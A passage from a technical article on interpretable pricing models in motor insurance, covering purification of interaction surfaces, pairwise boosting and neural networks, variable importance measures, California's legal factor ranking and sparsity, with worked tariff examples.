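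In charts A, the surface is 0.470 (the logarithm of 1.6) for a young driver with a powerful car and zero elsewhere. With equal weights, the row for young drivers averages 0.235. Moving this average to the main effect of age leaves −0.235 for ordinary cars and +0.235 for powerful ones in that row. The column averages are now −0.1175 for ordinary cars and +0.1175 for powerful ones. Moving these to the main effect of power leaves a checkerboard of plus and minus 0.1175, which gives charts B. With equal weights, one pass is always enough. With unequal weights it may take several, and more if the two factors are strongly correlated, though in simulations by Lengerich and colleagues the first pass made almost all of the adjustment.

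Purification can change what a model appears to show. Lengerich and colleagues trained a boosting machine limited to pairwise interactions on Californian house prices, and its surface for latitude and longitude showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. The surface had been offsetting the main effects, and purification removed the high prices there. They also trained models to imitate the COMPAS scores. Before purification, many of the boosting machine's main effects had the opposite sign to those in other additive models. Afterwards, they largely agreed.

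The result still depends on the weights. In the example with the 300 surcharge, young drivers have a relativity of 1.26 against experienced drivers if all four cells get equal weight. If 30% of each age group drives a powerful car and the weights reflect this, the relativity is 1.15. Portfolio weights have a clear meaning because they average over the cars people actually drive, but the curve then moves whenever the mix of customers changes, even if no price does. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the right choice, but it is seldom known. An insurer that files purified curves should therefore state its weights and keep them fixed when it compares one year's tariff with the next.

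### The weaker condition in the Actuarial NAM

Laub and colleagues use a different safeguard, the centring and overlap penalty described earlier, which they call marginal clarity. They multiply the values of a curve s and a surface h for each policy, average the products and add the absolute value of that average to the training loss as a penalty.

The functional ANOVA condition is stricter than marginal clarity. It forbids a surface from overlapping with *any* curve in one of its factors, whereas marginal clarity forbids overlap only with the curve the model fitted. If that curve is zero everywhere, the overlap is zero whatever the surface contains.

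In the four-cell tariff, suppose a quarter of the drivers of each kind of car are young. The model could set the curve for age to zero and put the whole effect of age in the surface for age and power, as +0.441 for young drivers and −0.147 for experienced ones. The surface averages zero overall and the penalty is zero. But the row for young drivers averages 0.441, so the functional ANOVA condition fails, and purification would move the effect back to the curve for age, where a reader expects it. The penalty can also miss part of the age effect. If the fitted curve for age is a straight line, the surface can contain a U-shaped effect of age that is uncorrelated with the line.

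Laub and colleagues let a pair into the model only if both of its factors mattered on their own, which makes an entirely flat curve unlikely. But they then retrain all the terms together, and only the penalty keeps the main effects and interactions separate. As printed, the penalty formula compares each surface with only one of its two curves, although the conditions it is meant to approximate cover both. This matters for their Belgian model, where four main effects shrank when the pairs were added. Laub and colleagues think the four factors explain more together, which is plausible for latitude and longitude. Leakage of main effects into the surfaces would produce the same pattern, and purifying the five surfaces would distinguish the two explanations.

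After the model is finished, the insurer can still tabulate each neural network on a fine grid and purify the table. The curves may become less smooth, because purification moves noise from the surfaces into them. This is a particular risk for the Actuarial NAM, which applies its smoothness penalty only to the main effects.

### Correlated rating factors

Purification determines how to divide a model's predictions into main effects and interactions. It doesn't help choose between two models that fit the data equally well, and correlated rating factors often produce such models.

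Suppose every customer in an insurer's data got a licence at 18. One model lowers the link-scale prediction by 0.02 for each year of age, and another lowers it by 0.02 for each year since getting the licence. The two models give every past customer the same price, so no test on these data can tell them apart. Then a 40-year-old applies who passed the driving test last week. The model based on age gives this person the same price as other 40-year-olds, while the model based on experience gives the price for an 18-year-old, which is 55% higher.

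Real correlations are rarely perfect, but the data may still only weakly distinguish the models. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* describes a simulation in which the outcome depended directly on three variables, one of which was the square of a fourth variable plus a little noise. When the researchers replaced that variable with the fourth, the test error of a neural additive model rose by only 2%, though the model now attributed the effect to the fourth variable.

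Some modellers add a penalty for correlation between the fitted curves. If two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model keep one and drop the other, but the choice is arbitrary. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* also tested the penalty on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9. As the penalty grew, the curves became less correlated but remained nonlinearly dependent, so the separate effect of each input was still hard to distinguish. The paper recommends showing experts several good models instead of one. An insurer's actuary would then see both the model based on age and the one based on experience before deciding how to price late starters.

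Correlation also affects what a correct curve means. In the French motor data, new drivers start at bonus-malus level 100 and move down with each accident-free year, so most young drivers have high levels. The age curve compares a 20-year-old with a 40-year-old *at the same level*. At level 100, the 40-year-old has either just started driving or has had accidents. The curve is therefore a poor guide to how much more young drivers pay, which is what most people would use it to find out.

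### Testing for transparency

The basic test is whether the charts reproduce the price exactly. A validator takes a sample of policies, looks up each term in the charts, adds the terms and the constant, reverses the link function and compares the result with the price the system quotes. The two should agree except for rounding. InterpretML documents this identity for its own additive models, so the check takes one line of code. The validator should test the price the customer pays as well as the model's output, because the charts omit later adjustments such as a minimum premium or a cap on renewal increases.

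The validator must use the same curves and surfaces for everybody, not just check that the contributions add up. SHAP values for a black box also add up, but the amount for being 22 can differ from one 22-year-old to the next. Charts A and charts B both pass the reconstruction check, so detecting a misleading split between main effects and interactions takes a separate check that each row and column of every surface averages zero.

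A supervisor who has only a price calculator can use the difference of differences. For two factors, with everything else about the customer fixed, it is:

ln(price with both) − ln(price with the first only) − ln(price with the second only) + ln(price with neither)

The result is zero for the four-cell tariff. To check a claim that a model contains only main effects and pairwise interactions, the supervisor repeats the calculation with a third factor changed. Suppose the four prices above apply in one region, and another region has the same prices except that the young driver with the powerful car pays 1,600. The difference of differences is zero in the first region and 0.170 in the second, so age, power and region interact jointly. One such change disproves the claim, but matching results only make it more likely, because the supervisor cannot try every combination.

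Friedman's H-statistic, which the statisticians Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008, gives one number for a pair across a whole portfolio. It uses partial dependence, the averaging behind the plots described earlier:

H² = Σ (PDᵢⱼ − PDᵢ − PDⱼ)² / Σ PDᵢⱼ²

PDᵢ and PDⱼ are the centred partial dependence functions of the two factors, PDᵢⱼ is the one for the pair, and the sums run over the policies. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. With one customer in each cell, H² is one third for the tariff that adds 300 only for young drivers with powerful cars. For the original tariff it is zero in logarithms and 0.026 in money.

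Because H² is a share, it can be large for a pair of features that barely affects the prediction. For example, a faint checkerboard pattern with no main effects has an H² of 1. Lou and colleagues add that the statistic can show spurious interactions where data are scarce. A dishonest insurer might also be able to manipulate it, as Xin and colleagues did with partial dependence plots.

The remaining test measures how much worse a model predicts when its interactions are limited to pairs of factors. An analyst fits one model that can combine any number of factors and another that can combine only two, then compares their loss on the test data. This is easy with a boosting machine, because trees of depth one produce a model without interactions and trees of depth two produce one with pairs. To test a single pair, the analyst compares a full model with one that cannot combine those two factors.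 Lou and colleagues describe this version as accurate but very slow, and one implementation took almost a week on 10,000 records.

A model limited to main effects and pairs may predict almost as well as an unrestricted one even when higher interactions are present. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) simulated data that contained interactions among three variables. When the variables were correlated, models limited to pairs could still beat an unrestricted boosting machine, because main effects and pairs captured part of the three-way effect. This result supports using the restricted model, but it does not show that a black box an insurer already uses is free of three-way effects.

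### Pairwise boosting

Lou and colleagues designed the GA²M to bring an additive model close to the accuracy of a black-box model. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* is a fast, two-stage implementation of the method.

In the first stage, the algorithm fits the main effects. It sorts each numeric factor into bins, then fits a tiny tree that uses only driver's age and adds a small fraction of the tree's predictions to the model. It does the same for each of the other factors and repeats the cycle for thousands of rounds. Because the steps are small, the effect is divided among correlated factors and the order of the factors does not matter. The sum of all the trees for age is a table with one number for each bin, which is the curve for age.

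In the second stage, the algorithm freezes the curves and looks for pairs of factors that explain the remaining errors. Fitting a full surface for every pair would take too long, so a procedure called FAST uses a crude approximation. It cuts each of the two factors once, which makes four quadrants, and predicts the average error in each. It tries every position for the cuts and records the best result. FAST ranks the pairs by how much they reduce the error, and the modeller decides how many to keep. The algorithm then fits their surfaces by boosting in small steps, as it did for the curves. To price a policy, the model looks up one number per term, adds them and applies the inverse link function.

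Fitting the main effects first is meant to keep them out of the interaction surfaces, but does so only imperfectly. Lengerich and colleagues purified a GA²M that predicted deaths in intensive care. The curve for age barely changed, while the curve for a blood test that appeared in many interactions changed considerably.

FAST also makes mistakes. On a simulated problem with 11 true pairs and 10,000 records, it ranked ten of them at the top but placed a false pair above the eleventh. If a factor is strongly correlated with one in a true pair, FAST may propose the wrong partner. In one such test, the false pair's weight fell quickly once the algorithm fitted the surfaces together, so the final ranking was less misleading than the initial search. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, however, reports a simulation with three-way interactions in which the Explainable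 Boosting Machine did much worse than two other models limited to pairs when the correlation between the variables was 0.5.

Software settings can also change the charts. Since February 2024, InterpretML has by default mixed the strict rotation through factors with "greedy" steps, which update whichever factor improves the fit most. According to its documentation, this may change the learned curves. An insurer that refits its tariff after updating the library could therefore have to explain new curves to a regulator even if its customer and accident data had not changed.

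Lou and colleagues compared the GA²M with other models on ten datasets, none of them about insurance. The table gives the average error relative to a GAM without interactions:

| | Predicting a number (5 datasets) | Predicting a class (5 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| GAM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GA²M | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

They suggest that pairs do so well because complicated functions are hard to estimate from limited data, so a simpler model's stability makes up for its lost flexibility. On a letter-recognition task, however, the GA²M got 8.6% of cases wrong and the random forest 6.2%, a large gap that doesn't show in the averages. On five of the datasets, the GA²M used 1,000 pairs. Each pair can be inspected as a heatmap, but nobody is going to read a thousand of them, so these results are evidence that pairs are accurate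 but don't show that the models were readable.

### The pairwise interaction network

Richman and colleagues built a neural network with the same additive form. Their Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Network prices a French motor policy with nine rating factors in four steps:

1. The network turns each factor into a list of ten numbers. A small network does this for numeric factors, and a table for categories such as vehicle brand.
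2. It forms 45 units: one for each of the nine factors alone and one for each of the 36 pairs. Each unit combines the lists of its factors with ten further numbers that belong to that unit and are learned in training.
3. It passes all 45 combinations through one shared network. The outcome for each unit is limited to the range from 0 to 1, with a straight ramp in between, which imitates a yes-or-no question in a decision tree but without the sudden jump.
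4. It multiplies each unit by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and takes the exponential to get the claim frequency.

Sharing one network keeps the total to 4,147 parameters. The Actuarial NAM, by contrast, trains a separate network or grid for every term. On the French test policies, the pairwise network did better than every other model in the comparison:

| Model | Test deviance (hundredths) | Deviance removed |
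|---|---|---|
| GAM, no interactions | 23.956 | 5.9% |
| Transformer, ensemble | 23.711 | 6.8% |
| Pairwise network, average score of ten single fits | 23.740 | 6.7% |
| Pairwise network, ensemble of ten fits | 23.667 | 7.0% |

Researchers have adapted transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to tables of data. The transformer can combine any number of factors and still scored worse, so the restriction to pairs did not visibly worsen the fit on these data. The lead over the transformer is small, though, at 0.044. The scores of the single pairwise fits had a standard deviation of 0.025, and all the models were tested on one split of one dataset. The much larger gap of 0.289 between the GAM and the pairwise ensemble is better evidence that interactions matter for French motor claims.

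The best score also raises a problem for transparency. Richman and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks. If they averaged the predicted frequencies, the ensemble is no longer a sum of pairs on the link scale, even though each network is. For example, suppose we average the four-cell tariff with a second model that charges everyone 500. Neither has an interaction in logarithms, but their average charges 500, 700, 625 and 925, and the logarithms of these prices have a difference of differences of 0.056. Similarly, averaging models with pairs can create interactions among three or more factors. Averaging on the link scale avoids this, because the average of sums of pairs is also a sum of pairs. An insurer that wants charts that add up to its prices should average the logarithms and check whether the ensemble is still as accurate.

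The network has no constraint that centres its units or keeps main effects out of the pairwise units. The unit for age and bonus-malus level may contain much of the effect of age, so a plot of it does not show the interaction alone. Purification on a grid would solve this too, but the reader would still have 36 surfaces to look at.

Richman and colleagues looked for the most important pairs by freezing the fitted GAM, adding one pair at a time and recording how much the test deviance fell. Bonus-malus level with vehicle brand helped most, followed by bonus-malus level with region. Once they had added the first pair, the best next addition was driver's age with bonus-malus level, ahead of bonus-malus level with region. The H-statistic picked out largely the same pairs in a different order. It measures how strongly two factors interact inside a finished model, whereas the stepwise method measures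 how much a pair improves a model that lacks it. An actuary deciding which interaction to add to an existing GLM needs the stepwise method, applied to validation data so that the test data stay untouched.

The interaction between age and bonus-malus level also has a sensible explanation. Drivers under 40 with a low level for their age get a lower prediction than older drivers at the same level. A young driver can reach a low level only by avoiding accidents almost from the start, while an older driver has had more years to get there.

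## Variable importance

A reader can study every curve and surface in a tariff without learning which rating factors matter most. Laub and colleagues therefore ask that a pricing model also rank its factors by their influence on the output. But "influence" can mean how much a factor moves prices across the portfolio, how much accuracy the model loses without it, or how much it moved one customer's price. Each meaning has its own formula, and the rankings often disagree. Even GLMs have no generally accepted importance measure, according to *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026).

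### Three measures

To measure how much a factor moves predictions, Laub and colleagues use the variance of its shape function:

importance of factor i = (1/(n − 1)) Σₖ sᵢ(xᵢₖ)²

Here sᵢ(xᵢₖ) is the height of the curve for factor i at policy k's value, and n is the number of policies. Each curve averages zero, so squaring its height measures how far it moves a policy from the average. A flat curve scores zero. Claims do not appear in the formula, so a factor that the model uses badly can score as highly as one it uses well.

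Accuracy needs a measure that includes claims. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle a factor's values among the policies, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate:

model reliance = loss after shuffling / loss before shuffling

A result of 1 means the model does not rely on the factor, and a result of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. Insurance results stay close to 1 because most of the loss is due to chance. In the French motor data, a model with no rating factors has a loss only 6% higher than the GAM's. The difference between the losses before and after shuffling is therefore easier to read than their ratio.

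For one customer's price, analysts commonly use Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP charts. They start from the average prediction and reveal the customer's rating factors one at a time, recording how much the prediction moves at each step. Because the order can matter, they average over all possible orders:

ψⱼ = (1/q!) Σ [ν(C with j) − ν(C)], adding over all orders of the q factors

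C is the set of factors revealed before factor j. The function ν gives the average link-scale prediction when the factors in C have the customer's values and the others take values from the portfolio. Richman and colleagues explain one French customer's price this way. The prediction was 0.463 below average on the link scale, equivalent to a 37% lower claim frequency. The customer's bonus-malus level and local population density contributed most to the reduction.

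Averaging the absolute Shapley values over many customers ranks the variables for the portfolio. In a sample of 1,000 French policies, bonus-malus level came first, driver's age second and area code last.

### A rare surcharge and a common one

Suppose a tariff triples the price for 1% of customers, perhaps those with a recent drink-driving conviction. Another factor raises the price by 25% for half of them. For a yes-or-no factor, the variance on the link scale is p(1 − p)(ln r)², where p is the share of customers who pay the relativity r:

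- Rare factor: 0.01 × 0.99 × (ln 3)² = 0.0119
- Common factor: 0.5 × 0.5 × (ln 1.25)² = 0.0124

The ranking puts the common factor first, although the rare one triples some customers' prices. Other measures applied to the same tariff give very different results. The deviance figures below assume that the relativities are correct, that the two factors are unrelated, and that customers with neither factor average 0.1 claims a year.

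| | Relativity 3.0 for 1% | Relativity 1.25 for half |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the link scale | 0.0119 | 0.0124 |
| Average absolute Shapley value | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Rise in average Poisson deviance after shuffling | 0.0049 | 0.0028 |
| Shapley value for a customer who pays the surcharge | 1.088 | 0.112 |

The factors are almost equally important when measured by variance, because squaring gives extra weight to large effects. Without squaring, the common factor is five times as important as the rare one. Shuffling puts the rare factor first, because Poisson deviance heavily penalises charging a customer a third of the right price. None of these results is a mistake, so a ranking means little without the name of its measure. An insurer should also report each factor's largest relativity, because any average over the portfolio can hide a severe effect on a small group.

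### The Belgian importance shift

Laub and colleagues calculated the variances twice for their Belgian motor model. They first used ten small models with main effects only and averaged each factor's variance over the ten, because networks with different random starting points can learn different curves. They then used the final model with its pairwise surfaces, in which policyholder age, longitude, car age and latitude were less important on their own.

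Their explanation is that the factors work better in pairs, just as latitude and longitude together identify a place but each alone identifies only a line on the map. Each of the four factors also appears in at least one of the five pairs. Bonus-malus level did not lose importance and appears in none of them.

Leakage of main effects into the surfaces could also explain the shift, and it can change the variances a great deal. With equal numbers of customers in the four cells, the two sets of charts for the boosting machine with the 300 surcharge have these variances:

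| | Charts A | Charts B (purified) |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of age | 0 | 0.0138 |
| Main effect of power | 0 | 0.0138 |
| Interaction | 0.0414 | 0.0138 |

Age has no importance of its own in charts A, but in charts B it is as important as the interaction. The Actuarial NAM's overlap penalty does not rule out this kind of leakage from single factors into interaction surfaces, so some of the importance that the four factors lost may have moved into the surfaces without any change in how the model prices those factors.

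The training procedure may also have contributed. Laub and colleagues trained the ten small models without a smoothness penalty, then applied one to all six numeric curves in the final model. Smoothing usually flattens a curve's peaks and dips, which lowers its variance. Purifying the surfaces would not remove this effect, so a fair comparison also requires refitting the model with only main effects and the final model's penalties.

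Adding up the variances of every term that contains age would not solve the problem, because the total is 0.0414 with charts A and 0.0276 with charts B. The totals differ because the surface in charts A also contains the main effect of power. The insurer has to purify the surfaces before adding the variances. Shuffling avoids this issue because it uses only the model's predictions, which are the same for both sets of charts.

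### Correlated factors

Correlated rating factors share some information, and the measures differ in how they attribute it. Suppose driver's age alone reduces the deviance by 4.0%, years with a licence alone by 3.8%, and the two together by 4.2%. Car power is unrelated to either and reduces it by a further 1.0%.

| | Deviance removed by the factor alone | Deviance lost if the insurer drops it and refits | Shapley share |
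|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's age | 4.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Years with a licence | 3.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Car power | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first column marginal importance and the second conditional importance. Car power ranks last by marginal importance and first by conditional importance. The Shapley share averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the insurer could add the factors to the model, so it splits the contribution that age and experience have in common between them. The three shares add up to the 5.2% that the factors remove together.

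When many factors overlap, sharing the credit among them can make each one look unimportant. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) lists cases in which each measure comes out near zero. A factor that works only through interactions has almost no marginal importance. One with a close substitute has almost no conditional importance, and if it has many substitutes, its Shapley share is also close to zero. An insurer that uses a dozen variables from the same credit report could therefore find that each one scores low, even if credit history as a whole affects prices more than anything else. Shuffling all twelve together would reveal their combined effect, and Fisher and colleagues' definition allows for groups of variables.

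Shuffling also has trouble with correlated factors. Shuffling age but not years with a licence creates the same impossible customers as a partial dependence plot. The model has never seen such customers, so its predictions for them may be nonsense, yet they count towards the importance of age. Shuffling age only among customers with similar experience avoids this but leaves age little room to vary. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that, for a linear model with two normally distributed factors of correlation ρ, importance measured this way shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ². In the French data that Xin and colleagues used, the correlation between age and licence years was 0.92, at which the formula leaves about 15% of the importance that the factor's coefficient implies.

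Some statisticians still prefer shuffling a factor among similar customers because they consider impossible customers a worse problem than underestimated importance. Zhu and Apley consider the two problems equally serious. Their alternative moves each policy a short distance along the factor, to values near its own, and accumulates the resulting changes in the prediction. It needs no impossible customers, and in an additive model without interactions it gives the variance of the factor's curve.

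The choice of importance measure should depend on what the user wants to know. A supervisor who asks how strongly the tariff depends on age needs a measure of the existing model. If that model is additive, the variance of the age curve is a reasonable one. An insurer deciding whether it can stop collecting licence dates should refit the model without them and measure the loss of accuracy.

### Equally good models

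All these measures can give a precise answer for one model and a different answer for another that predicts equally well. In the earlier example of customers who all got a licence at 18, one tariff relies entirely on age and the other not at all.

Fisher and colleagues respond by measuring a whole set of good models. They choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collect every model in some class, such as all linear models, whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference. They call this the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest model reliance in the set:

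[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [smallest MR(f), largest MR(f)], over all f in the Rashomon set

If the smallest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the factor. If the largest is close to 1, none relies on it much. For age in the example, the range runs from 1 to the reliance of the tariff based on age alone. A supervisor can conclude that the insurer chose to use age when a good model that did not rely on it was available.

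They also applied the method to COMPAS, the secret score for predicting rearrest, by collecting models that predicted the score fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in it. This conclusion holds only if at least one model in the set depends on those variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can verify.

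Finding the whole set is difficult, and Fisher and colleagues left the case of neural networks open. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) has since introduced a way to collect every near-optimal combination of variables for GLMs with a fixed maximum number of terms. GLMs are the type of model insurers use most, but the method does not cover additive neural networks.

For decision trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) shows how much a single model can mislead. It compared the importance ranking from the best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on another and −0.22 on a third. Using the best 100 trees raised these figures to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. However, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) demonstrates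 that a range of importance taken from a Rashomon set can change when analysts resample the data, so they still need to check many samples as well as many models.

### Objections to Shapley values

Critics object to how much computation Shapley values require, how they treat correlated factors, and the credit they give to factors that made no difference.

Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation because they average over every order in which the factors can be added, and nine rating factors have 362,880 orders. Richman and colleagues use a result showing that any one order and its reverse are enough when a model has no interactions among three or more factors. Calculating the values for 100 customers took them 23 seconds on an ordinary laptop. If the model has no interactions at all, one order is enough, and each factor's Shapley value is the height of its centred curve.

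When factors are correlated, an analyst must choose how to fill in the ones not yet revealed. Drawing their values from the whole portfolio creates impossible customers, while drawing them from customers who resemble this one can give credit to factors the model does not use. Zhu and Apley show the second problem with two factors of correlation ρ, where the model uses only the first. When they average the squared Shapley values, the first factor gets (1 − 3ρ²/4) of its squared coefficient and the unused factor gets ρ²/4. At a correlation of 0.9 these shares are 0.39 and 0.20, so the unused factor gets about half as much importance as the one that sets the price. An insurer explaining a tariff should therefore draw from the whole portfolio. In an additive model the impossible customers cause no problem, because each factor's curve depends only on that factor's value.

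The usual Shapley scores can mislead even when the factors are unrelated. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), they can give the most importance to a completely unimportant factor and none to a critical one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that arbitrarily many models have scores that mislead in this way.

The boosting machine with the 300 surcharge shows how this can happen. An experienced driver with a powerful car pays 500, and the average price over the four equally common kinds of customer is 575. Revealing the powerful car first raises the expected price from 575 to 650. Revealing it after "experienced" changes nothing, since experienced drivers pay 500 whatever they drive. Averaging the two changes gives Shapley values of +37.50 for the powerful car and −112.50 for age. The customer would read that the car adds 37.50 to the price, but switching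 to an ordinary one would save nothing.

*The Explanation Game* attributes the problem to the function ν, not to Shapley's method of averaging, and proposes a different function based on logic. In the example, ν could be 1 if the revealed factors are enough to determine the price and 0 otherwise. Age would then get all the credit and the car none. This would better show which facts determined the price, but the numbers would no longer add up to the difference between 500 and 575. A company has to decide whether it wants to explain which facts determined the price or what makes up that difference.

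Some critics also question whether shares of importance should add up to a fixed total. If two factors have equal effects but are strongly negatively correlated, their effects mostly cancel across the portfolio, leaving little total variance to divide. Zhu and Apley point out that a measure with a fixed sum would then rate both factors as unimportant, even though changing either one changes the price.

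Importance scores that add up to a total are still useful for dividing explained deviance, where the total has a clear meaning. Acemoglu and colleagues did this for American car insurance data, modelling the number of claims among customers who had at least one. Their model had 13 factors and explained 3.4% of the deviance. Type of car accounted for about 30% of that, and whether the car was red came third with about 13%. As shares of all the deviance, these are only 1.0% and 0.45%. A ranking that showed only relative shares could make the colour of the car look much more important than it is.

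### California's legal ranking

California decides by law which factors must matter most in motor insurance. Voters approved the rule in 1988 as part of Proposition 103, after a ballot argument, quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), that good drivers throughout the state would pay less and bad drivers more. Section 1861.02 of the Insurance Code, in the version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2026, requires insurers to apply these factors in decreasing order of importance:

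1. The driver's safety record
2. Miles driven each year
3. Years of driving experience
4. Other factors that the insurance commissioner adopts and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss

The California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights* section defines importance with a formula:

weight of a factor = Σᵢ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B

Rᵢ is the relativity of category i after "balancing", which for a multiplicative tariff means scaling the relativities so that they average 1. Eᵢ is the category's share of exposure and B is the base rate. The weight is therefore the average absolute difference, in money, between what customers pay and what they would pay if the factor had no effect. Each optional factor must weigh less than driving experience.

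Suppose the base rate is 500. A fifth of drivers have violations, with a relativity of 1.5; half drive long distances, with a relativity of 1.2; and a tenth are new drivers, with a relativity of 1.8. The average relativity for driving record is 1.10, so the balanced relativities are 1.364 for drivers with violations and 0.909 for the rest. The weight of driving record is (0.2 × 0.364 + 0.8 × 0.091) × 500, or about 73.

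| | California weight | Variance on the link scale |
|---|---|---|
| Driving record | 72.7 | 0.026 |
| Annual miles | 45.5 | 0.008 |
| Driving experience | 66.7 | 0.031 |

This tariff is unlawful because experience outweighs miles. To correct it, the insurer can pull the relativities for experience towards their average:

new relativity = (old relativity − average) × correction factor + average

With a correction factor of 0.68, the weight of experience falls to 45.3, just below that of miles. New drivers now pay 1.53 times as much as experienced ones instead of 1.8 times. If 1.8 was accurate, they pay about 13% less than their expected cost and everyone else pays about 2.6% more.

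The regulation also lets the insurer raise the weight of miles. A correction factor of 1.47 brings it to 66.8, and drivers who cover long distances then pay 1.31 times as much as the rest. The corrected weight may exceed that of experience, the next variable, by at most 0.25. Both tariffs comply with the same ranking, but they charge different customers more.

Ranking the factors by variance would give a different order, with experience first in the original tariff and still about twice as important as miles after the first correction (0.016 against 0.008). The legal formula uses absolute distances, so it gives little weight to severe effects on small groups. In the corrected tariff where experience has a weight of 45.3, an optional factor that added 25% to the price for half the customers would weigh about 56 and violate the required order, while one that tripled the price for 1% of customers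 would weigh about 19 and comply.

The formula does not use claims. California's ranking reflects a view about what should determine premiums, so an insurer can comply with it even if another factor predicts accidents better. As a test, however, the ranking is more complete than the interpretability requirement it resembles, because the regulation specifies the calculation and allows only three sources of data: all the vehicles the company currently insures, the data it used for a related analysis of its rating factors, or a dataset that the Department of Insurance may publish.

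### A testable requirement

An insurer that wants a comparable internal standard has to specify the measure, the population and how stable the ranking must be. It might adopt this rule:

*Using all policies in force on 1 January, rank the rating factors by the variance of their purified link-scale terms, and list interactions separately. Treat driver's age and years with a licence as one factor. Report the largest and smallest relativity of each factor. In at least 18 of 20 refits on resampled policies, the same five factors must come top.*

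An importance figure should include the date of the population it describes, because importance can change even when prices don't. If the share of customers who pay the triple price doubles from 1% to 2%, the variance of that factor rises from 0.0119 to 0.0237, and it becomes more important than the common surcharge.

Resampling is necessary because a single ranking does not show how stable it is. *AICO* (2025) reports each factor's median, highest and lowest rank over ten rounds of training and testing, and an insurer could publish the same figures. The threshold of 18 in 20 is a 90% standard, which *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) also uses to test whether repeated runs of an explanation method return the same top features.

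The order within the top five needs a stricter check. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves a simple condition for two factors with independent scores. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their average scores over many runs, with μ₁ the larger, and σ₁² and σ₂² the variances of those scores. If

σ₁² + σ₂² ≤ ε(μ₁ − μ₂)²

then the first factor outranks the second with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The common and rare surcharges score 0.0124 and 0.0119. To guarantee their order with 90% probability, the standard deviation of each score would have to be about 0.0001, or 1% of the score itself. The condition is cautious, since it holds for any distribution, and scores from the same refit may not be independent. But few insurers will estimate a relativity that applies to 1% of their customers anywhere near that precisely, so they should report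 the two factors as tied.

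## Sparsity

Sparsity requires a pricing model to use few rating factors. Ranking the factors by importance doesn't determine how many to keep. Laub and colleagues ask that a model include only features that experts know or believe to have a significant effect on the prediction. To apply this, an insurer has to decide what to count and how small an effect must be before it can drop a term.

### What to count

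Suppose a tariff uses driver's age in 10 bands, 22 regions and 11 car brands, and has one interaction, between age and region. It has three rating factors and four terms (three main effects and the interaction). It has 43 levels, where a level is one age band, region or brand. It also has 230 fitted parameters: a constant, 9 for age, 21 for region, 10 for brand and 9 × 21 = 189 for the interaction. Each factor needs one parameter fewer than it has levels, because one level serves as the reference. An actuary could shorten this tariff in at least three ways:

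| | Rating factors | Terms | Levels | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tariff | 3 | 4 | 43 | 230 |
| Drop car brand | 2 | 3 | 32 | 220 |
| Drop the interaction | 3 | 3 | 43 | 41 |
| Merge the 22 regions into 6 | 3 | 4 | 27 | 70 |

Dropping the brand leaves the fewest factors to collect and defend, dropping the interaction leaves the fewest numbers to check, and merging regions leaves the fewest levels.

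*Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of interpretability methods for insurance, describes sparsity as a limit on the number of non-zero parameters. This definition suits a GLM but not a neural network. For example, Laub and colleagues choose main effects using small networks with layers of 20 and 10 units. Such a network has 261 parameters for one numeric factor, but the reader sees a single curve. For decision trees, researchers usually count the final groups. In an additive model, the natural unit to count is the term, because each term is one chart.

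A model with few terms can still use many rating factors. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (Agrawal and Broderick, 2021) makes this point about scientific data with thousands of variables, and it also holds for a tariff. A tariff with six pairwise interactions and no main effects has only six terms, but it can use 12 different factors, and the insurer would have to ask customers about all of them.

### When a linear model has too many terms

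A GLM with 500 separate variables is as exact as one with five, since each coefficient still gives the effect of its variable when the others stay fixed. But there are now 499 others, many of them correlated, and hardly any two real customers differ in only one variable. More variables are also kept by chance. If 400 of the 500 have no real effect, a statistical test at the usual 5% level will still keep about 20 of them, and the table of coefficients doesn't show which ones they are. Laub and colleagues accept Lipton's argument that GLMs and decision trees may stop being interpretable when they contain many variables.

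*Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends short models for practical reasons, because people can more easily find mistakes and typing errors in them and work out how changing one input would change the result. But according to the survey, a shorter model is not always more interpretable, because people resist very simple accounts of complicated matters. Its example is a loan model made of several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for history of default, with a final model that combines their results. This has more terms than a single short scorecard, but a loan officer can examine one part at a time. According to the survey, sparsity also almost always means losing some accuracy, especially in extremely small models.

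### Penalties and stepwise selection

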